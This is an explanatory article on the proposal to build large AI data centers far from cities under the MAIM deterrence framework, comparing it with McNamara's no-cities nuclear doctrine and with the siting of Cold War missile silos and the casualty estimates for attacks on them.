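# Building AI Data Centers Away from Population Centers to Limit Civilian Harm

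## What is the proposal to build AI data centers far from cities?

Under this proposal, states would build their largest data centers for developing AI far from large numbers of people, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the proposal in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper on how rival powers, above all the United States and China, might get safely through the arrival of superintelligence. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every intellectual task. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang at the time ran Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI.

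The proposal is one short paragraph under the heading "Build Datacenters in Remote Locations". The three authors note that the nuclear superpowers put missile silos and command posts far from major cities. They call this city avoidance, which here refers to where the defender builds, not what the attacker targets. They suggest by analogy that large AI data centers should also be built in remote areas, so that cities are not in the crossfire if someone attacks one. They give no distance, costs or estimate of lives saved.

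The paper covers the idea only briefly but includes it in its executive summary, which Hendrycks reprinted in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), a post announcing the paper. Accounts of the proposal give slightly different reasons for it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, building away from cities is meant to keep an attack from growing into a wider conflict. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), lists rural siting among the plan's four main areas of work and describes the aim as sites that a rival could target without civilian casualties.

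These reasons are compatible and connected, because a government that has lost a building is probably under less pressure to retaliate severely than one that has lost ten thousand citizens. Sparing nearby residents is worthwhile even if it doesn't limit escalation, but the claim about escalation is a prediction about how governments behave and needs its own evidence.

It is also unclear how much the idea matters to the people who proposed it. Six months later, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) listed the plan's recommendations but left out remote siting. The omission may mean little, since the paper was a response to critics who had attacked other parts of the plan.

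### What an AI data center is

An AI data center is a building or campus of specialised chips for training or running AI models, together with its power and cooling. The chips sit in servers, which are mounted in racks. According to the International Energy Agency's guide *Energy demand from AI*, a data center also has storage systems, networking equipment, batteries and backup generators for power cuts, and a grid connection. Cooling takes about 7% of the electricity at efficient large sites and over 30% at less efficient sites that firms run for themselves. An attacker can stop the work without hitting the chips, because they shut down without power or cooling.

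The industry usually measures data centers by electric power. According to the IEA, a traditional data center draws 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI data center can draw more than 100, as much as 100,000 households use. The research institute Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at 824. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. The equipment is also dense, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that by 2027 a single advanced rack the size of a large refrigerator could need as much power at its peak as 65 households.

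Much of a country's compute (its capacity to train and run AI models) can therefore sit in a few places that are very hard to hide. Connor Martin notes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and laborious to build.

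What a data center's chips are used for matters as much as its location. To train a model, thousands of chips process huge amounts of text, images or other data, and after each batch the software slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training can last for months, and the chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers like to keep them close together. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to answer requests. Each request is small and separate from the others, so many sites can share the load. An attack on a training site delays the next model, while an attack on a site that runs models cuts off the people and businesses using the current one.

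Some data centers host everyday cloud services such as email, payments and maps, some were built purely for AI, and some handle both. Ukrainian drones hit sites of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, and Martin notes that two of those sites handle both cloud services and AI.

### Threatening to punish and threatening to disrupt

Deterrence means getting an opponent to hold back by making it expect a bad outcome if it acts. One way is to threaten to punish it afterwards. Nuclear deterrence by mutual assured destruction (MAD) works this way, since neither side dares to launch while the other could still retaliate. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for US policy, recommends a far milder threat, in which Washington would commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions against any state that steals an AI model's weights or attacks American AI infrastructure.

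A state can also deter a rival's AI project by threatening to disrupt it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang build their plan on this kind of threat and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), but Hendrycks and Khoja explain that MAD relies on retaliation while MAIM relies on pre-emption, which they compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that a threat of disruption can work even when nobody can prove who carried it out. A developer who expects the project to be disrupted has a reason not to start it, whoever is responsible.

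Location matters because a state that wants to disrupt an AI project has to attack it where it is, which puts the people living near the chips at risk. A state that wants to punish its opponent can instead choose any target the opponent values.

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to work

The argument starts from the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence might invent weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, and could then dictate terms to everyone. If the state instead lost control of the system, it would endanger everyone, including its allies. Rivals are in danger either way, so Hendrycks and his co-authors expect them to act before the project succeeds.

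Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without humans and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then very quickly become too large for anyone to close. They consider a recursion a usable red line because, on most projections they know of, it would still take months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves rivals time to respond.

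Rivals also have the means, on this account. The hardware fills buildings so large and hot that a developer cannot easily put them underground, security at most AI companies is lax, and only a few fragile supply chains produce the best chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible responses as an escalation ladder, an ordered set of hostile steps from mild and covert to severe and open:

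1. **Espionage.** Intelligence services find out what the rival is training, and where.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run, so that the model turns out worse than its developers expected.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers shut down a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant and accept that everyone will notice.
4. **Kinetic attack.** The rival uses physical force, such as missiles or drones, against the data center.
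5. **Threats to other assets.** The rival threatens things that have nothing to do with AI, and the dispute becomes an ordinary military crisis.

If the scheme works, no government escalates very far, because each knows that the others could wreck a reckless project and so does not begin one. If a government does begin, the milder steps on the escalation ladder also serve as warnings. A government whose training run is sabotaged learns that a rival has noticed and is prepared to do more. Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect this deterrence to last forever, but they want it to hold for some years, until states can agree on limits that they can verify. Critics dispute much of the plan, including whether rivals can see each other's progress well enough and whether sabotage would stop a determined government.

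The whole case for building data centers far from cities depends on the fourth rung, kinetic attack, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang regard as a last resort that states will probably not need. Distance makes no difference on the first two rungs, because spying on or hacking a training run does not injure people nearby. It makes little difference on the third, because a disabled power plant may also supply distant homes. On the fifth, the threatened assets could be anywhere, including in cities.

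They may be right for now, but that could change. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) broadly supports deterrence in the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). But it warns that if leading AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the scheme would depend on threats of missile attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The location of data centers would then matter more as digital security improved.

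None of this is settled policy. *AI Security Priorities* calls the lack of a clear American deterrence posture on AI a significant gap. But the underlying idea is under active discussion in Washington. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that officials rehearse a scenario in which China nears AGI, to work out when and how Washington might intervene to prevent it.

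### Remote siting among the other stabilising measures

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list remote siting among several ways to keep this arrangement from leading to war. They also want rivals to explain the escalation ladder to one another, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of an invasion. They want states to get better at disabling AI projects by hacking, so that they have an option to use before missiles. Finally, they want inspections to help each side tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs consumer services. AI systems might do some of the inspecting by reading the code on site and reporting only a yes or no, which would protect company secrets.

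All of those measures make a kinetic attack less likely. Remote siting is meant to limit civilian harm if one happens anyway. It also takes longer to arrange than the others. Diplomats can clarify an escalation ladder in a few rounds of talks, but a gigawatt campus is hard to move once it is built.

Remote siting is meant to protect nearby civilians, not the data center. A campus in open desert is at least as easy to hit as one in a suburb, which suits the plan because it needs each side's projects to stay within the other's reach. Hendrycks and Khoja even advise states against hardening AI facilities in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

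### What the passage leaves open

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang never say how far from a population center a data center should be. This makes it hard to tell whether Stargate Abilene, third on Epoch AI's list, qualifies. It is about 150 miles west of Fort Worth, but it is named after a Texas city of roughly 125,000 people. The answer depends on how large a population must be to count and on which weapon is considered, since a nuclear missile threatens a much larger area than a drone with a small warhead.

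It is also unclear which facilities the advice covers. "Large" could mean the 100-megawatt sites that are now common or only the few largest. Training sites are the obvious candidates if the worry is the next, stronger model, but a rule that covered only those could miss what rivals fear, because an intelligence recursion would itself be a vast fleet of running models. The IEA has also found that AI's energy use has "already shifted decisively from training to inference", as *The IEA Weighs in* quotes it. Power stations raise a similar problem. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates the MAIM argument to cover strikes on energy infrastructure as well as compute, and a power station that supplies a remote campus may also supply a city.

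*Against racing to AGI* points out that some of what drives AI progress, such as better algorithms and hardware, does not depend on big clusters of chips in particular places. Arnold makes much the same point with DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 whose developers needed far less infrastructure than their American competitors. A siting rule can therefore affect only the part of AI development that needs giant data centers. That part is still substantial, since a single campus can draw over 1,000 megawatts, but a state that feared attack would have one more reason to shrink it.

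The advice is for governments, but private companies build and own most of these facilities in the United States, and they choose the sites for their own reasons. Electricity is a major factor. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, companies are choosing states like Texas because natural gas is plentiful there and regulation is light. This may put some campuses far from large cities at no cost to the government. For the others, somebody would have to pay for the longer power lines and data cables, and the three authors do not discuss who would.

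The proposal also leaves it unclear whether both rivals must move their data centers. A state can protect its own citizens by building far from cities without anyone's agreement, which is an advantage because most arms control needs a partner. But if only one side moves, an attacker who cares about civilian deaths, or about how the world would react to them, will find that side's isolated data centers much easier to hit than those its rival keeps in cities. A government that noticed this could decide that its chips were safer in a city.

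Whether the proposal would reduce overall harm to civilians depends on how it changes the chance of an attack and how much of the harm would occur near the site. Let *p* be the chance that someone attacks a given data center near a city, *L* the deaths and injuries near the site, and *R* the harm further away, such as hospitals losing their records or people being unable to make payments, measured on the same scale. The expected harm is then *p* × (*L* + *R*). Moving the site far from the city cuts *L* to almost nothing and leaves *R* unchanged, but it may change the chance of attack to a new value, *q*, so the expected harm becomes roughly *q* × *R*. The move reduces expected harm as long as *q*/*p* is smaller than 1 + *L*/*R*. If the local and distant harm are equal, an attack can become nearly twice as likely before the benefit is gone. If the distant harm is nine times the local harm,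 an increase of about 11% in the chance of attack cancels the benefit.

How much of the harm from an attack on a data center falls on the people who live near it? Does reducing the danger to them make an attack more likely?

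## Did nuclear powers plan to spare each other's cities?

The United States did for a while, at least in public. In 1962 Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, announced that in a nuclear war American forces would aim first at Soviet military targets, and would spare Soviet cities if the Soviet Union spared American and allied cities. This became known as the no-cities doctrine. The Soviet Union never accepted the offer, and by 1966 McNamara had stopped making it.

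Strategists call an attack on an enemy's weapons and forces "counterforce" and an attack on its cities and economy "countervalue." McNamara proposed fighting with counterforce attacks and keeping countervalue attacks in reserve as a threat.

### The war plan that Kennedy inherited

The American war plan of 1961, SIOP-62, combined air bases, missile sites and cities in a single target list, and gave the president no option to strike the bases without also striking the cities. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, a first strike with the whole force would have used 3,423 nuclear weapons and killed an estimated 285 million Russians and Chinese.

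The US Navy had wanted to target only cities. According to *The Ups and Downs of Counterforce* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Navy argued in 1959 that being able to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet population centers was enough to deter Moscow, and that 45 Polaris missile submarines would nearly provide that ability. This was a version of "minimum deterrence", and its great appeal was its low cost.

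The case against it came from RAND, a California research institute that was not neutral. American Heritage's *Scientists At War* (2026) describes how RAND worked under contract to the Air Force, which owned the bombers and land-based missiles that a counterforce strategy would need.

Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, attacked the assumption that a threat to kill about ten million Russians would always deter the Soviet Union. The country had lost more than twice that many people in the Second World War and recovered. Soviet leaders who expected an American first strike, which might kill 150 million, could decide that losing ten million was the smaller risk. War might also start by miscalculation, and Washington would then need a way to limit the damage and end it. Wohlstetter and Rowen did agree with their opponents that the United States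 should hold some weapons back after its first response to help end the war. They rejected any simple choice between "city-busting" and counterforce, and asked for several plans and for communications that would keep working through days of attack.

William Kaufmann, another RAND analyst, briefed McNamara on a strategy of this kind in February 1961. In a Columbia University thesis, Li (2016) defends Kaufmann as more realistic than some of his RAND colleagues. The journalist Fred Kaplan had complained that these strategists relied on calculation despite having hardly any data, a criticism that bears on the casualty figures below.

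### The offer at Athens and Ann Arbor

McNamara first presented the policy in May 1962, to a closed meeting of NATO ministers in Athens. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* (1966), a classified digest of McNamara's statements, records part of the speech. He told the ministers that the alliance should approach nuclear war much as it had approached conventional war, by destroying the enemy's military forces while trying to preserve allied society. He said that aiming only at cities, or at a mixture of civil and military targets, had "serious limitations" both for deterring a war and for fighting one. This was a criticism of both the Navy's idea and the plan then in force.

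McNamara gave the public version on 16 June 1962, in a commencement address at the University of Michigan that a magazine later abridged as *McNamara's “No Cities” Speech*. He said the main objective in a nuclear war should be "the destruction of the enemy's forces, not of his civilian population". Even after a massive surprise attack, he argued, the allies would have enough striking power in reserve to destroy Soviet society if driven to it. Soviet leaders who hit only military targets would still have their own cities to lose, which gave them a strong reason to spare American cities.

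McNamara's own department had estimated in February what such restraint might be worth. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) covers a war that begins with a Soviet first strike:

| What Soviet forces attack | Deaths in the United States | Deaths in Western Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and military targets | 75 million | 115 million |
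| Military targets only, with bombs exploding at ground level | 56 million | 85 million |
| Military targets only, with bombs exploding in the air over unprotected targets | 25 million | 15 million |

Sparing the cities would have saved 50 million American lives in the best case and 19 million in the other. Fallout explains much of the gap. A bomb that explodes at ground level throws up radioactive dust, which the wind carries to people far from the target. The analysts assumed that about 80% of Americans would have improvised fallout protection, and warned that without it casualties would be 50 to 80% higher. So even if Moscow had accepted and kept the bargain, tens of millions of people could have died.

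The same estimate includes the threat meant to enforce the bargain. In the versions where American forces retaliate only against military targets, the analysts held back Polaris missiles for "war termination bargaining". Firing them at Soviet cities would have killed another 30 to 35 million people.

### Why leave an enemy its cities?

The economist Thomas Schelling, who had spent time at RAND, gave the fullest explanation in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He distinguished taking something by force from getting it by threatening to hurt. An army can seize a bridge whether or not the enemy agrees, but to make a government stop fighting, it has to influence that government's decision. Only damage the government can still avoid gives it a reason to stop. Soviet leaders could end a war to save Moscow, for example, only if the city had not already been destroyed.

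An attacker also loses little by waiting to destroy cities. Burning a city does not stop missiles that are ready to launch, so an attacker who destroys every city in the first hour gains almost no military advantage and gives up its best means of getting the enemy to accept terms. Schelling described intact cities as hostages. He thought deterrence should continue during a war, because a war that had already begun could still get much worse.

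McNamara reasoned the same way. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, he told the American Bar Association in February 1962 that the United States might try to end a war on favorable terms by using its forces as a "bargaining weapon".

Sparing cities to hold them hostage could work only if the two governments were still able to negotiate. Both would have to survive the opening attacks, stay in touch with their own forces and be able to order them to stop. Each would also have to recognise, in the first hours of a nuclear war, that the other side was holding back, and believe that its own restraint was encouraging the other's. The doctrine could have saved a great many lives, but it depended on a continuing threat to kill the people it spared.

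### Why the doctrine faded

McNamara never got a Soviet answer he could use. Four years after McNamara's Ann Arbor speech, the Joint Chiefs of Staff still wrote that "No Soviet response is known". Soviet officers did publish hostile responses. Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, a former chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued that a plan to win by destroying the enemy's forces could not be based on retaliation and made sense only for a side that meant to attack first and by surprise.

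He had a point, because missiles that have already left their silos can't be destroyed there, so counterforce works best for whoever shoots first. Wohlstetter and Rowen had noticed a version of this problem on their own side in 1959. Some opponents of minimum deterrence held that even a surprise attack could do little to an enemy's forces, but that an American counterforce reply, under far worse conditions, could make a real difference. If the reply works, the surprise attack should work better. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that in an exchange where Soviet forces attacked both cities and military targets, 75 million Americans would die if the Soviet Union struck first, and about half as many, 38 million, if the United States struck first without warning.

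McNamara replied that the Soviet Union probably would not fire everything at once, so there would be launchers left to attack. He may have been right, but according to Shapley (1993) in *Promise and Power*, a biography of McNamara, the doctrine's main problem was that, despite official denials, it made him sound as though he were planning a pre-emptive first strike.

Counterforce was also expensive, and it was hard to say when to stop. A Pentagon target list for mid-1967, attached to the casualty estimate, covers American retaliation for a Soviet first strike. With 15 minutes' warning, 510 warheads would destroy 79% of the targeted urban and industrial floor space. The other 3,854 warheads were for military targets. Analysts assigned 400 of them to 100 hardened missile sites and expected to destroy only 42% of those sites. Each new Soviet silo could therefore justify several more American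 warheads, and the Air Force was already asking for many more missiles than McNamara wanted to buy.

The allies also objected to the Ann Arbor speech. McNamara used much of it to attack small national nuclear forces, which he called "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". Britain already had such a force and France was building one. McNamara opposed them because they threatened the bargain to spare cities. Small forces were useful mainly against cities, and a single French bomb on Moscow could end the arrangement while Washington was still holding back. He therefore wanted central control of all the alliance's nuclear weapons. Shapley writes that London and Paris were furious because they saw this as an attempt to take away their independent control.

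Members of the public worried that a limited nuclear war would be easier to start because it looked survivable. American officials partly wanted Moscow to draw a similar conclusion, since it would make a threat to start a nuclear war easier to believe. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, these officials hoped the approach would convince Soviet leaders that even a conventional attack on Western Europe might bring a nuclear response.

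The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that by 1966 McNamara had "outwardly fallen back" from the no-cities doctrine. He now emphasised assured destruction, the ability to absorb a full nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's society. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, he said the United States needed this capability to deter a nuclear attack.

Assured destruction limited how many weapons McNamara needed, since there are only so many large cities. Between the 1962 and 1967 budgets, spending on strategic offensive forces fell from $7.6 billion to $5.1 billion while the whole defense budget rose from $44.9 billion to $61.4 billion. The doctrine also changed his view of Soviet missiles that the United States could not destroy. He said they were not necessarily bad for the United States, because a government that trusts its missiles to survive is under less pressure to fire them early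 in a crisis.

### Limited options and the rule about civilians

McNamara changed what he said in public more than he changed the targets. The war plan that took effect later in 1962 did offer a president separate options. *Targeting for Strategic Deterrence* (1983), by the strategic analyst Desmond Ball, lists them, starting with Soviet nuclear forces, then other military targets away from cities, then military targets near cities. Planners who wanted to spare cities had to sort military targets by whether the Soviet Union had put them near cities.

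Limited nuclear war returned to public debate in January 1974. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, who had earlier worked at RAND, announced a change in targeting, and President Nixon signed NSDM-242, a directive telling planners to prepare smaller strikes. Planners were to leave some vital targets intact but under threat, and control the pace of attack, so that the enemy had a chance to reconsider. This was close to Schelling's argument, but Nixon made no public offer to spare Soviet cities if the Soviet Union spared American ones. The directive also told planners to target resources the Soviet Union would need to recover after a war, and many of those were in cities.

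American officials then made a narrower promise. In January 1983 William Clark, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, assured the US Catholic bishops that the United States did not target the Soviet civilian population "as such". This did little to reassure the bishops, who pointed out in their pastoral letter that year that American planners had identified 60 military targets in Moscow alone. Official guidance in 2013 ruled out intentionally targeting civilians and directed planners to minimise harm to them from attacks on other targets.

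Unlike the offer at Ann Arbor, this rule does not depend on what the enemy does. But it protects civilians much less than it sounds. All 60 targets in Moscow could be legitimate under it, and striking them would still kill the people living around them.

### Where an attacker aims and where a defender builds

Hendrycks and colleagues use "city avoidance" to mean a defender's choice of where to build data centers, whereas McNamara's city avoidance was a promise about where American warheads would land. The two policies require very different things of the other side.

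His promise could work only if Soviet leaders believed it, made the same promise and kept it under nuclear attack. Both sides also needed weapons accurate enough for the other to see that its cities were being spared. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could not see how Soviet forces would destroy American bases without seriously damaging urban areas, or how Americans would tell an attack on their bases from an attack on their cities.

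Remote siting doesn't require rivals to promise to spare each other's cities. It can limit civilian harm as long as an attacker is trying to hit the data center and has a weapon accurate enough to land close to it. So the failure of the no-cities doctrine is weak evidence against remote siting. But one objection to the doctrine also applies here. An attack expected to kill fewer people may be easier to threaten or carry out.

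Remote siting also protects people less than a plan to spare cities would, because it leaves every city as exposed as before to a deliberate attack. Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM would exist alongside nuclear deterrence without replacing it. A state that had just destroyed a desert data center could still hold its rival's cities hostage in Schelling's sense.

The two kinds of city avoidance help each other. An attacker's restraint does little to protect a city with a target in the middle of it, as the bishops saw. Distance between targets and cities also makes restraint easier to check. If a missile lands in a city and the nearest AI data center is 200 miles away, the attacker will struggle to claim the missile was aimed at the data center.

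Remote siting also lasts longer than a promise not to target cities. In Shapley's account, McNamara began backing away from his policy almost as soon as he stated it, and a president can drop a targeting promise within hours. Because a data center stays where it is built, remote siting is more dependable, but a government can do little for people who already live beside one.

The superpowers separated military sites from cities less consistently than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. They put most of their missile silos in thinly populated regions, but some command facilities were in or near major cities. The Pentagon is across the river from Washington, and the Soviet defense ministry was in the middle of Moscow.

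## Do missile silos in thinly populated regions keep nuclear attacks away from cities?

Missile silos in thinly populated regions only partly keep nuclear attacks away from cities. Silos on the Great Plains put most of the blast from an attack far from cities, but fallout could still have killed millions of people downwind, and many other American nuclear targets were next to cities. Hendrycks and colleagues base their advice about data centers on missile siting, and write that the superpowers "intentionally" kept silos and command posts away from cities, but civilian safety was only one of several motives.

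### Why the Air Force chose the northern plains

From the mid-1960s the United States kept 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos, mostly on the plains. The Air Force had first imagined a single "missile farm" and considered sites as far south as Georgia, Texas and Oklahoma. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile Deployment and Site Selection*, the Air Force chose northern sites because early Minutemen fell short of their intended range of 5,500 miles. The shortest route to the Soviet Union ran over the North Pole, so missiles in northern silos could reach more targets.

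*The Missile Plains*, a history of the Minuteman program and its South Dakota sites, gives the other requirements. Silos had to be far enough inland to be out of range of missiles launched at sea, and far enough apart that one warhead could not destroy several. They also had to be on American soil, because a foreign host might demand a say in their use. To save money, the Air Force ran them from existing bomber bases. The history's account of how the Air Force chose the regions does not mention population.

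Other official accounts do cite sparse population as a reason for where the silos were built. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missiles on the Great Plains* lists it as one of three major reasons, along with distance to the Soviet Union and warning time. The first missile field was around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where few people would die in an accident or attack. Malmstrom also had a good road network and plenty of public land that was easy to acquire.

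Concern for civilians was probably real, but the plains suited the Air Force in so many other ways that it's hard to say how much that concern influenced the choice of sites. The locations of missiles that did not need a northern site are a better test.

### Silos and command posts beside cities

The Titan II could reach the Soviet Union from Arizona, and its warhead had the explosive energy of nine million tons of TNT. The Titan Missile Museum's *Titan II History* says the Air Force deployed 54 Titan IIs, with 18 around each of three air bases at Tucson, Little Rock and Wichita. The Arizona Daily Star reported in June 1960 that the sites around Tucson were 20 to 35 miles from the city. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, a Titan veteran says crews knew a Soviet missile was aimed at every one of them.

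An older missile, the Atlas F, was kept in twelve silos around Dyess Air Force Base in Texas. Dyess is on the edge of Abilene, which now has one of the world's largest AI data centers.

Some command posts were remote. Each group of ten Minuteman missiles had its own underground launch control center, at least three miles from the nearest missile. But higher-level headquarters were often near large populations. *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel, 1986) modelled a Soviet attack on American nuclear forces and assigned two one-megaton warheads each to the White House, the Pentagon, the bomber and missile headquarters outside Omaha, and Cheyenne Mountain, which overlooks Colorado Springs.

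Bomber and submarine bases also put targets near cities. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study for Congress, estimated that the immediate effects of an attack would put more than 600,000 people at risk around Mather Air Force Base, near Sacramento, and more than 200,000 around the submarine base near Charleston. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force moved bombers to 40 civilian airports, many of them near major cities. This made the bombers harder to destroy on the ground, but it gave the Soviet Union new reasons to strike populated areas.

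The Air Force put missiles on empty land when that was also convenient, but it generally accepted missile sites near a city if it already had a base there.

### The sponge argument

By the 1970s, missiles had become accurate enough to threaten fixed silos, while submarines were still very hard to find. The Air Force used the vulnerability of its silos as an argument for keeping them. In 1978 its chief of staff, General Lew Allen, called them "a great sponge" that would absorb Soviet warheads. Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear weapons researcher, tells this history in Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack* (2023).

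If an attacker needs *w* warheads to be reasonably sure of destroying one silo, attacking *S* silos uses up *S* × *w* warheads. At two warheads each, attacking the 1,054 American silos of Allen's time would have used up 2,108. There are now 450 silos, and Philippe assumes one or two warheads for each, so the total is 450 to 900.

An attacker with *N* warheads that aims *w* at each of *S* silos has *N* − (*S* × *w*) left for other targets, including cities. The silos physically protect cities only if this remainder is small, and in the 1980s it was very large. Daugherty and colleagues modelled an attack that hit every silo and many other targets with almost 3,000 warheads, perhaps a third of the Soviet total, which would have left roughly 6,000. In separate calculations, they found that 100 one-megaton warheads could kill up to 56 million Americans, depending on the targets and how far the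 fires spread.

Defenders of the silos argue more convincingly that the silos greatly increase the number of warheads a disarming attack would need. Without them, most American nuclear weapons outside the submarines at sea would be at a handful of bases. Warrior Maven, a military commentary site, counts two submarine bases and three bomber bases, and doubts that Russia would leave these alone just because the silos were gone. An enemy might be tempted by an attack that needed a dozen warheads but deterred by one that needed hundreds. By this argument, the silos protect cities by making war less likely, so they don't have to absorb warheads once a war begins.

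Critics think the silos make war more likely. Collina and Vikram (2019), in *Why Are We Rebuilding the ‘Nuclear Sponge’?*, call the nuclear sponge a bizarre idea that has outlived whatever use it had. Philippe worries most about a false alarm. The Air Force keeps the missiles ready to launch within minutes of a warning, because they might not survive if the president waited. If the president launched them on a false warning, the United States would have started a nuclear war, and the retaliation would probably hit American cities.

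Launching missiles on warning of an attack also undermines the sponge. In their 1976 *Scientific American* article "Limited Nuclear War", the physicists Sidney Drell and Frank von Hippel asked what use there was in destroying a silo that might be empty by the time the warhead arrived. An attacker who expects empty silos has less reason to aim at them and can save those warheads for other targets.

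An attacker can also build more warheads. China has been digging new silos, and Philippe told Wisconsin Public Radio that if it deploys 300 more missiles, American planners will want at least 300 more warheads to destroy them, and China can then add another 200. Each side's sponge grows along with the arsenal it is supposed to absorb.

The Air Force wants to replace all 400 Minuteman missiles with a new missile, Sentinel, by the mid-2030s. *Forced Into the Right Decision?* (Fetter, 2026) looks back at a 2019 article, "A Cheaper Nuclear Sponge", which argued that the Pentagon could save tens of billions of dollars by extending the Minuteman's life instead. An old missile in a silo absorbs as many warheads as a new one, so the sponge argument supports keeping silos but not buying Sentinel.

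Supporters of the new Sentinel missile need other reasons to build it. Cimbala and Lowther, in *Nuclear Modernization and the Sentinel ICBM*, argue that all three parts of the nuclear force need modernizing to deter attack, reassure allies and give a president options in a crisis. Warrior Maven reports that the House voted 309 to 118 in favor of Sentinel, but Philippe told The Daily Cardinal (2026) that nothing prevents the government from canceling it.

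### How many people would an attack on the silos kill?

In March 1974 Schlesinger, who had announced the change in targeting two months earlier, told senators that a limited attack on military targets might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. He never explained where these numbers came from. In September he returned with a computer-calculated estimate of about 800,000 deaths from an attack on every American silo.

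Some senators didn't believe this figure either, and the Office of Technology Assessment asked a panel of outside experts, including Drell, to check it. The panel had two main objections. The Pentagon had modelled an attack that was not designed to destroy as many missiles as possible, which would have been an odd choice for Moscow. The Pentagon had also assumed that city residents would know where to find fallout shelters with supplies for 30 days.

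The Pentagon ran the numbers again in July 1975, and the deaths rose sharply. Later researchers changed the targets, the weapons and the weather:

| Estimate | Assumed attack | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 1974 | One 1-megaton warhead on each of 1,054 silos, with extensive civil defense | 800,000 |
| Pentagon, 1975 | Two 0.55-megaton warheads on each silo, one exploding at ground level and one in the air | 5.6 million |
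| Pentagon, 1975 | Two 3-megaton warheads on each silo, one exploding at ground level and one in the air | 18.3 million |
| Pentagon, 1975 | Two 1-megaton warheads on each silo, both at ground level, plus strikes on 46 bomber bases and 2 submarine bases | 16.3 million |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1979 | Silos only, across several government studies | 2 to 20 million |
| Daugherty and colleagues, 1986 | Almost 3,000 warheads on 1,215 silos, bases, command posts and other nuclear targets | 13 to 34 million |
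| Philippe, 2023 | One 0.8-megaton warhead on each of 450 silos | 340,000 to 4.6 million |

The hypothetical attack that killed 5.6 million people would have destroyed only 42% of the silos. The one using three-megaton warheads would have destroyed 80%, leaving the United States with more than 200 missiles. Drell and von Hippel concluded that no attack could be militarily worthwhile and also cause few casualties.

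The 1986 estimate was probably not slanted on the silos alone, even though von Hippel, one of its co-authors, was a critic of limited nuclear war. When his group used the Pentagon's assumptions about how much radiation kills and left out cancer, they got 4.9 million deaths, close to the Pentagon's 5.6 million. Their much higher total came mostly from adding targets the Pentagon had left out, many in urban areas, and from allowing for bigger fires, later cancers and weaker resistance to radiation.

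The Office of Technology Assessment gave no best estimate but said that anything below 8 to 10 million deaths required quite optimistic assumptions. Philippe's lower estimates do not contradict this, because there are now fewer than half as many silos and he assumed an attack with one warhead per silo. He also assumed that people would be warned and would shelter for at least four days. Without adequate shelter, the deaths could double.

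Remote silos in other countries are no safer for the people downwind. The Office of Technology Assessment cites an unpublished government analysis in which an American attack on Soviet silos killed 3.7 to 27.7 million people, depending on the weapons and the shelters. China's new Ordos field is close enough to Beijing that the number of deaths there would depend heavily on the wind. According to *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks* (2023), about half of Beijing's 21 million people could die after a strike on China's silos, even with advance warning to shelter.

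### Why empty land did not contain the harm

A missile silo is an underground concrete tube built to survive a nearby explosion. To be sure of destroying it, an attacker has to explode a warhead at or near ground level. The fireball then vaporises thousands of tons of soil, which mixes with radioactive material from the bomb and rises about eight miles. The heavier particles fall back within a day or so as fallout.

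The physicists Drell and von Hippel estimated that the fallout particles take about eight hours to come down, so a wind of 20 miles per hour would carry them 160 miles. They also analyzed an attack on the 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in central Missouri, with two one-megaton warheads exploding at ground level at each silo. In a 20-mile-per-hour wind, the area where fallout would kill people indoors stretched to the border between Illinois and Indiana. At 60 miles per hour, it reached Virginia.

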